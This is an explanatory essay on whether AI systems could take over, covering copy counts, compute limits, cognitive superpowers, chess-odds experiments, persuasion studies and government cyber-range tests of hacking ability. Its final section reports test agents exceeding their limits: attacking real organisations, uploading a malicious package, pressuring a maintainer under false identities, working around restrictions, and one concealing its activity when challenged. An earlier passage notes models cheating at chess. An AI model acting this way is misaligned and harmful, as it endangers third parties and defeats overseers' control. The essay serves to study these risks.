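Research is different. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an article in Inference Magazine, describes a view common in San Francisco, in which a company runs millions of copies of an AI researcher that soon design much more intelligent successors. In reply to models of this kind, Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams that make the same discovery are worth little more than one. Doubling a factory's staff and equipment can double the number of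 robots it makes, but a second copy of the same blueprint is almost worthless. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results.

Some steps also have to wait for others. Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how strict this limit can be. If s is the share of a project that has to happen in sequence and n is the number of workers, then

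speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a tenth of a project has to be done sequentially, a thousand copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies finish it 10 times as fast. This assumes the copies divide the other nine tenths perfectly, which no large organisation manages.

Better tools can reduce the sequential share. An accurate simulator, for instance, would let the factory's engineers test many improvements at the same time. Trammell also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, partly because they can share code and experiment logs. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause one large jump in how many can usefully work together, but that a limit would remain. Nobody has measured that limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and recording when the extra agents start duplicating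 one another's work.

Copies also share their mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Statistics gives a simple version of this point. When n advisers each estimate something and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging the answers of

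n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisers. If r is 0.2, a million copies are worth five independent advisers. No one knows the right value of r for copies of current models, and it will differ from task to task, but Trammell says that they are much less varied than a human team of the same size. He expects developers to be able to change this by training copies differently. For an attempt at takeover it could be a serious weakness, because if one copy misjudged how people would respond, most of the others would probably misjudge it in the same way.

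Critics of Karnofsky's scenario argue that so many AI copies would be hard to manage. A trading company that suddenly received a million new employees would have to decide what each of them should do, who should report to whom and in what order the work should happen. AI supervisors could take over some of this, and firms will have had years of practice with weaker systems. The critics also doubt that the copies could quickly turn research into products, because a new drug needs clinical trials and official approval, and a new machine needs several rounds of physical prototypes and a factory. They add that governments would compete for human-level AI long before it arrived, and might use the chips for military work or to train a still stronger system instead of running hundreds of millions of ordinary researchers. At least one of these critics still finds a takeover plausible, and thinks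 that Karnofsky's conclusion does not depend on such large numbers.

That seems right, because a takeover would not need a population comparable to humanity's. Most of the 5 billion people of working age know nothing about computer security or weapons research, so they would add little to a contest over either. The number of specialists in a field is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. Even 5 million AI workers, the lowest of the estimates above, would outnumber them by 500 to one. Because work can only be divided so far, 5 million AI researchers would not make progress 500 times as fast, but they could try every promising idea that 10,000 people have to choose between.

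### The chips are busy

People own the chips and already use them for other things, so copies that worked on a project of their own would take capacity from customers who were waiting for it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, using figures for office workers and software engineers, that demand for large models could be from 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. The Blackwell chips could supply 500 million to 20 billion. Demand was growing by about ten times a year, roughly three times as fast as supply, and Anthropic had already reduced what its customers could use at peak hours.

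The chips are also spread among many owners. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies probably get less than half of the world's AI computing power, although their share is growing. OpenAI used only about 44 per cent of its own chips to run models in 2025 and used the rest for training and experiments. So no single model has nearly as many copies as the table shows, and a force of that size would have to include models from rival companies, which might not cooperate.

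These facts make it less likely that several hundred million copies would all work full time on defeating humanity, but they do less to rule out a smaller effort. One per cent of the 49 million streams projected for the end of 2026 is 490,000, which would still be a very large research organisation. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the copies do mostly useful work for years, and companies keep adding more because it is profitable. On that account, heavy demand for the copies' work increases their number, and it protects people only if the owners can tell what the copies are doing or can switch them off in time.

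Growth from hundreds of millions to billions would be harder to achieve by renting or buying hardware than Karnofsky suggests. However much money the copies earned, they could use only the chips that had already been made. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing only about 2.5-fold a year. Karnofsky's other route, running more copies on the same hardware, looks more promising. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that, but prices fell much faster than chip production grew. If this continues, installed chips that can run only a few million copies at a given level of ability this year could run many times that number next year.

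## What thinking better than humans would add

Millions of copies of a system no cleverer than a person would mostly do more of what people can already do. Bostrom had a different kind of advantage in mind. In *Superintelligence* he listed six tasks at which an AI system might far surpass humanity, and he called overwhelming skill at any one of them a "cognitive superpower". Each could turn thinking into control over the world:

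- Improving AI: a system that excels at AI research could make itself or its successors more intelligent, and so gain whichever other superpowers it lacks.
- Strategy: it could plan years ahead, anticipate how opponents will respond and wait for a good moment, which might let it beat a stronger side.
- Persuasion: it could recruit human supporters, talk its operators into giving it more access and influence what governments do.
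- Hacking: it could take computing power, money and secrets, and control machines connected to a network.
- Technology research: it could develop weapons, surveillance or automated factories that its opponents can't match.
- Making money: it could buy chips, labour and political influence, often without breaking any law.

Bostrom singles out skill at improving AI because it leads to all the others. But he thought a system could also start with a different skill. One gifted at strategy, for example, might get human programmers to improve it. The six skills also differ in how much they depend on the outside world. Weapons research needs laboratories and materials, and a business needs customers and a bank willing to open an account for it. The same gain in intelligence could therefore bring a lot of power through one skill and very little through another.

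### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Nobody can say what a superintelligence would do with such abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we can still predict the result. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person would have to play as well as Stockfish to foresee its moves, but anyone can foresee that it will win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the book's online supplement, applies this to AI systems that act in the real world, arguing that as they get smarter, it becomes harder to predict their actions and easier to predict that they will achieve their aims.

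*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that an AI that thinks better than humans would win a conflict with them, but it doesn't try to predict when a takeover would happen or what steps it would involve. Adler's review explains that the book treats the winner as an "easy call", like predicting that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt without being able to trace the individual molecules. The date and the steps are "hard calls". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's comparison of humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The book's argument relies partly on speed, since the switches in a chip flip so much faster than neurons fire that a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person.

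Yudkowsky's older essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains more clearly what such a prediction requires. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but is still confident of arriving. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. In chess, we know that Stockfish is skilled enough to win because both sides start with the same pieces and it has beaten people repeatedly. No superintelligence has fought a civilisation, and the two would not start with equal forces.

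### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have a way to make forces unequal. The stronger player starts without some pieces, which they call giving odds. They measure skill with Elo ratings. If two players have ratings A and B, the first can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player who is 200 points weaker than the opponent scores about 0.24 points a game. International masters are usually around 2400, and the best grandmasters are above 2700.

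In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal reports playing Stockfish after giving it various handicaps. With a rating of about 1100 against Stockfish's 3549, titotal had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. titotal tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, one for a pawn), titotal started with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, the score was 27 to 18. This raised titotal's lead from 30 to 50 per cent and left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

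Stockfish is not very good at giving odds, though. It looks for the best move against strong replies, and against perfect replies a side without a queen loses whatever it plays. Volunteers have adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, for these games by training it against programs that imitate human play, so it steers towards positions where people make mistakes. The table combines titotal's games with results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

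| Engine plays without | Engine | Human players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Stockfish | titotal, about 1100 | Human won 9 of 10 |
| Two bishops | Stockfish | titotal | About even |
| Rook | Stockfish | titotal | First human win after about 50 games |
| Rook | Leela | 17 players, 1900 to 2463, 90 minutes each | Engine won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Rook | Leela | Grandmasters in the world top 50, mostly 3 minutes each | Engine won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
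| Queen (human plays without a knight) | Leela | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster, mostly 3 minutes each | Human won 20–14 |

Only Xiong won the prize in the last of these contests. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at its slower time limit, and the next-best player lost 25–32. When Leela starts fast games without its queen, a human needs to be close to international master strength to break even. An amateur rated 1100 could beat Stockfish with the same advantage. The value of a lead in resources therefore depends heavily on whether the stronger player has learned how the weaker one makes mistakes.

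It also depends on how much time the human players have. Judged by its results, Leela without a rook played at a level of about 2900 when its opponents had three minutes and about 2300 when they had ninety, although Leela moved quickly in both. Even then, nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish. Players also have to know how to use an advantage. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800.

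*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which collects thousands of online games, cautions that its statistics probably overstate the engine's strength. In the discussion, a near-beginner who eventually beat Leela when it started with far fewer pieces explains that once it had only a few left, they could check every move it could make. This suggests that limiting a clever opponent's options may help more than trying to outthink it.

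These games are evidence against both the view that superior intelligence always wins and the view that a large material advantage makes people safe. They don't show how large humanity's advantage over an AI system would be. titotal thinks the advantage could be enormous if people caught the system early, because the system would face the world's armed forces while still relying on people for electricity and servers. A reader replied that catching it early is itself a contest of intelligence. In chess, both players know that a game is under way and can see all the pieces, whereas a misaligned system might conceal the conflict until it had gathered allies and resources.

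titotal accepts that secrets, betrayal and new technology generally favour the more intelligent side. A player can also go outside the rules. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, describes a study in which researchers set AI models to play Stockfish, and some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, used Stockfish itself to win. On the other hand, a chess engine can calculate exactly what each move leads to, which no system can do for a war or an election.

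### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think this way of comparing minds is a mistake. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Humans gain power by using tools, and AI is one of those tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. Their case does not require AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it strange that readers adopted their thesis after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5.

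In a related argument, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, he says, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill at abstract reasoning, then the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and physicists don't run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

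Part of this dispute is about the definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes, so the more intelligent side gets its way almost by definition. The substantive question is whether a system that surpasses people at science and programming will also surpass them at steering societies. One reader replied to Patel that in humans, different people have these talents, but a single AI system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is possible, but it leaves open how the system would acquire authority.

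Some outcomes may also be impossible for any mind to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 days, so measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the useful forecast by only 20 days. Narayanan and Kapoor think many important human affairs have a high "irreducible error" of this general kind, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the evidence will prove both predictions wrong.

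But a good plan doesn't always need a long forecast. The friend driving to the airport can't predict the traffic, but can take another road when one is blocked. An AI system that quickly noticed changes and adjusted to them could achieve a lot with short forecasts if it had good information and enough freedom to act.

New technology poses a different problem, because thinking faster does not make cells grow or metal cool faster. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would run advanced simulations, extract far more from existing data, design machines with enough margin to work despite remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately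 better than humans. The accuracy of simulations is also limited by the measurements behind them, which somebody has to take in the physical world.

The most general objection is that intelligence has diminishing returns. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, compares becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work hardly changes it. Chess is a counterexample, since engines kept improving long after they had passed the best humans, and Leela's odds play gained hundreds of rating points in about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but they believe few real tasks are like it.

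Even a small advantage in judgement can add up over many decisions. Someone who makes the right choice 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, has about an 82 per cent chance of being right on more than half of 100 independent choices. This helps a trader, who makes many small decisions, more than someone trying to take control, who has to get a few large ones right and may not survive one bad mistake.

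### How far AI already outthinks people

In mathematics, AI systems have begun to solve problems that the best mathematicians could not. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about maps built from polynomials. The claim was that if such a map's Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches space at each point) is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample disproves this in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

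In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a proof about the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that this takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP" (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof, showing that about n^1.9992 steps are enough. For a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring overhead. The result overturned a basic assumption of the field, but for now it gives whoever has it almost no practical advantage.

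Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time its training ends, and it goes on to take over the world. Kraus observes that in the story, companies adopt Sable with no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful AI rules. In reality, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026. So AI can reach this level of mathematics without gaining power over people, although we can infer little from this about what would happen if such a system tried.

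Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its answers can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Developers can therefore train models on vast numbers of problems and let them fail a thousand times before they succeed. A strategist, however, may get only one attempt, and may learn only years later whether the plan was good. Opponents also hide information, lie and change their behaviour once they notice the plan. Chess has opponents too, but an engine can practise by playing itself millions of times, which is not possible with a war or a coup.

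Better reasoning does help AI systems with strategy, because large plans contain many checkable parts, such as working software or a delivery schedule that meets its deadlines. But success in mathematics is weak evidence that they can handle the rest. Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and clients cooperate with freelancers far more than an enemy would.

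### Persuading people

An AI system that lacked authority, physical access or labour could try to get them from people. Researchers can measure how well AI changes people's minds, but they can't test how well this would work in a real takeover.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4 per cent of the cases where one of them did better. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent. If human debaters won over one person in three, GPT-4 would win over nearly one in two. Without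 the personal facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

Those human debaters had no particular reason to try hard. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for successfully steering quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 7.6 percentage points more often than the paid humans, and it was more persuasive than they were both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones.

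The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training models to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and giving them better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, mostly by having the models make many factual claims. The methods that increased persuasion also made those claims less accurate.

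Voters' attachment to a candidate is harder to change. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This effect was small, but roughly four times that of typical video advertisements in earlier elections.

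These results undermine any claim that AI can't persuade better than ordinary people. But they do not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The participants had agreed to talk and only had to choose an answer or report an opinion, whereas anyone who helped an AI system seize power would risk prison or worse.

A system that could talk to millions of people could find helpers even with a low success rate, but everyone it failed to persuade would be a risk. If one person in 100,000 agreed to help, asking ten million people would produce 100 helpers and 9,999,900 people who might tell someone. Paying people for ordinary work would attract much less attention, because they would not need to know what the work was for.

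## What AI systems can already break into

Hacking, one of Bostrom's six superpowers, would give an AI system access that people had refused it. Hacking is easier to test than persuasion or strategy, because researchers can build a network, tell a model to break in and see whether it succeeds. Much of the evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models before and after companies release them.

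### How researchers measure hacking ability

The simplest test is a single "capture the flag" challenge. A tester hides data in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to use the weakness to get the data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

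A challenge like this tests one skill in isolation, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that such challenges are often unrealistic and rarely include anyone watching for intruders.

Researchers can also ask how long a task a model can complete. For AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, researchers estimated how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, then worked out the length at which a given model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

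2^(12 ÷ d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster rate. By May 2026, eight months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing every task in the set that takes an expert eight hours or more.

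There were only six such tasks, and the longest takes 12 hours, so nobody can say how much longer a task the new models could have completed. AISI had timed experts on little more than a third of the full set and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend looks fairly solid. Leaving out any one of the earlier models still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results on software tasks from METR, an evaluation group, imply a similar 4.2 months. But AISI obtained its figures by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can complete.

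Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines, are harder. The model has to plan and follow a route from a starting point to a distant goal without help, and recover from its mistakes along the way.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

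With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The April version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

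When a task has many steps, a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that completed each step 96.3 per cent of the time would finish the range in about 30 per cent of its attempts (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). Raising its reliability to 98.4 per cent per step would double that to 60 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the calculation helps explain how, within a few months, models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly.

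Both ranges were easy targets in some important ways. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI meant its next range to stay difficult for longer. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the designers did not deliberately leave a route for models to find, and they knew of no way through. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra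 cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

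| Range | Target | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
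| Zero Energy | Research company with strong protections | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Research company with strong protections | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Research company with strong protections | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

News accounts disagree about how long GPT-6.2 Astra needed. The Jakarta Post reported just over five hours, but that was the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which draws on AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*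 (2026) points out, this compares passing a test with building one, and doesn't tell us how long human attackers would have taken.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They received only a goal and reached it by doing original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. Such research, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range, suggests that the models were doing more than repeating attacks described in their training data.

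Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence that the model can reliably break into this particular network. A model that succeeded only half the time would have about one chance in 4,000 of succeeding all twelve times. But every attempt was on the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence about how many other networks the model could break into.

At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. An AI system with many copies could therefore try thousands of networks and break into the ones with the weakest protection. This would be very useful for acquiring money or computing power, but less useful against a few carefully guarded targets, where an attacker can't move on to an easier one.

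AISI gives a long list of limits:

- It tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which make a model refuse or restrict help with hacking.
- Protective software ran automatically on the network, but no human or AI defenders watched for intruders or responded to them.
- An error in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer ones. They still had no passwords or other login details.
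- The goal was narrow. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, but did not have to stay hidden, keep their access or cause any damage.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

The lack of defenders is the most serious of these limits when judging whether AI could carry out a takeover. An intruder with 15 undisturbed hours can try many things that a security team might notice within minutes. The router error also matters, because it meant the models did not have to show they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the range.

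The missing safeguards matter less for whether AI could take control than for human misuse, because safeguards that stop outsiders from using a model for attacks may not restrain a misaligned model inside the company that built it, especially if its training to refuse has failed. Monitoring that can interrupt the model would still be an obstacle if it works.

The models had no internet access, which made their job harder. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so they had less to search but also no user mistakes to exploit. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human partner could improve them.

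In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

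Such abilities may not stay with a few companies for long. Haigh expects that anyone will be able to download a model comparable to Astra sometime in 2027, since AISI's work suggests that downloadable models are four to six months behind the leading ones. They were six to ten months behind in AISI's 2025 tests.

### What counts as a hardened target

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in its safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. It was the first to do so. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

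A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws, including the most severe kinds, in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a general aim, it can devise a new form of attack on hardened targets (those deliberately made difficult to attack) and carry it out from beginning to end.

OpenAI's evidence included tests in which experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It was able to run commands on the underlying computer through the browser, and it turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two more that nobody had reported. OpenAI later gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating, according to Thesis9, and AISI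 considers that Zero Energy supports the rating, particularly on the second condition.

This rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and to restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. That inconvenience makes it less likely that the company was exaggerating what its product can do.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reached a more mixed conclusion. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it worked with OpenAI to give the model 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones. These labels are only a rough guide, because Irregular assigned them by predicting how difficult each challenge would be, and Astra did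 better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group, "Elite".

Astra found serious flaws in real products. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server and read its data. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so this flaw alone would not let an attacker take over an ordinary computer. Irregular concluded that the model poses a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

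This seems to conflict with what OpenAI reported about its browser and operating system. The two may mean different things by "hardened", since neither defines it precisely enough to tell which systems qualify. OpenAI's tests also relied on experts, who may have gotten better results from the model. The disagreement matters because an AI attempting a takeover would have to get past some of the best-protected systems in the world. Astra's results make it hard to argue that strong protections are enough to stop such an AI, but they do not show that it could get past the strongest ones.

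Irregular's smaller challenges offer some evidence about detection, which Zero Energy did not test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success at finding and using flaws rose from 85 to 100 per cent, but success at evading defences rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. In the longer scenarios, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, average success rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Because the ability to avoid notice hardly improved alongside these gains, success on an undefended network may not carry over to a defended one, though that could change with the next model.

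AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics that many systems rely on for security. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and did not publish their methods. US security agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these flaws, and both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

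A flaw of this kind could be far more valuable to an attacker than a mistake in one company's network, because it might expose many organisations at once and an ordinary update could not fix it. The researchers who found these flaws told the government, which gave defenders a chance to act first. An AI system that found such a flaw and kept it secret would have a much greater advantage.

### Break-ins outside the simulations

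In several tests of hacking ability in the summer of 2026, AI agents acted outside the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which seven models made 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

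Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. One agent carried out most of the 19 in a single sustained effort, so they do not amount to 19 separate attacks. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

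Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic disclosed a broader set of problems in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026). Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

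In these incidents, Claude broke into systems that their owners were using and that nobody had chosen as targets. This answers the objection that success in a simulated network might not carry over to a real one. The incidents do not show how well Claude would do against an organisation that was expecting an attack.

They are much weaker evidence about what the models wanted. In AISI's tests, the agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been given. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or using the internet in this way, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is fictional has made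 a dangerous mistake without deciding to harm anyone.

Anthropic nevertheless judged its models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but the agent in AISI's most serious case edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. So a model can deceive people while pursuing an ordinary task, without any plan to gain lasting power. A future system that did have such a plan could use the same abilities.

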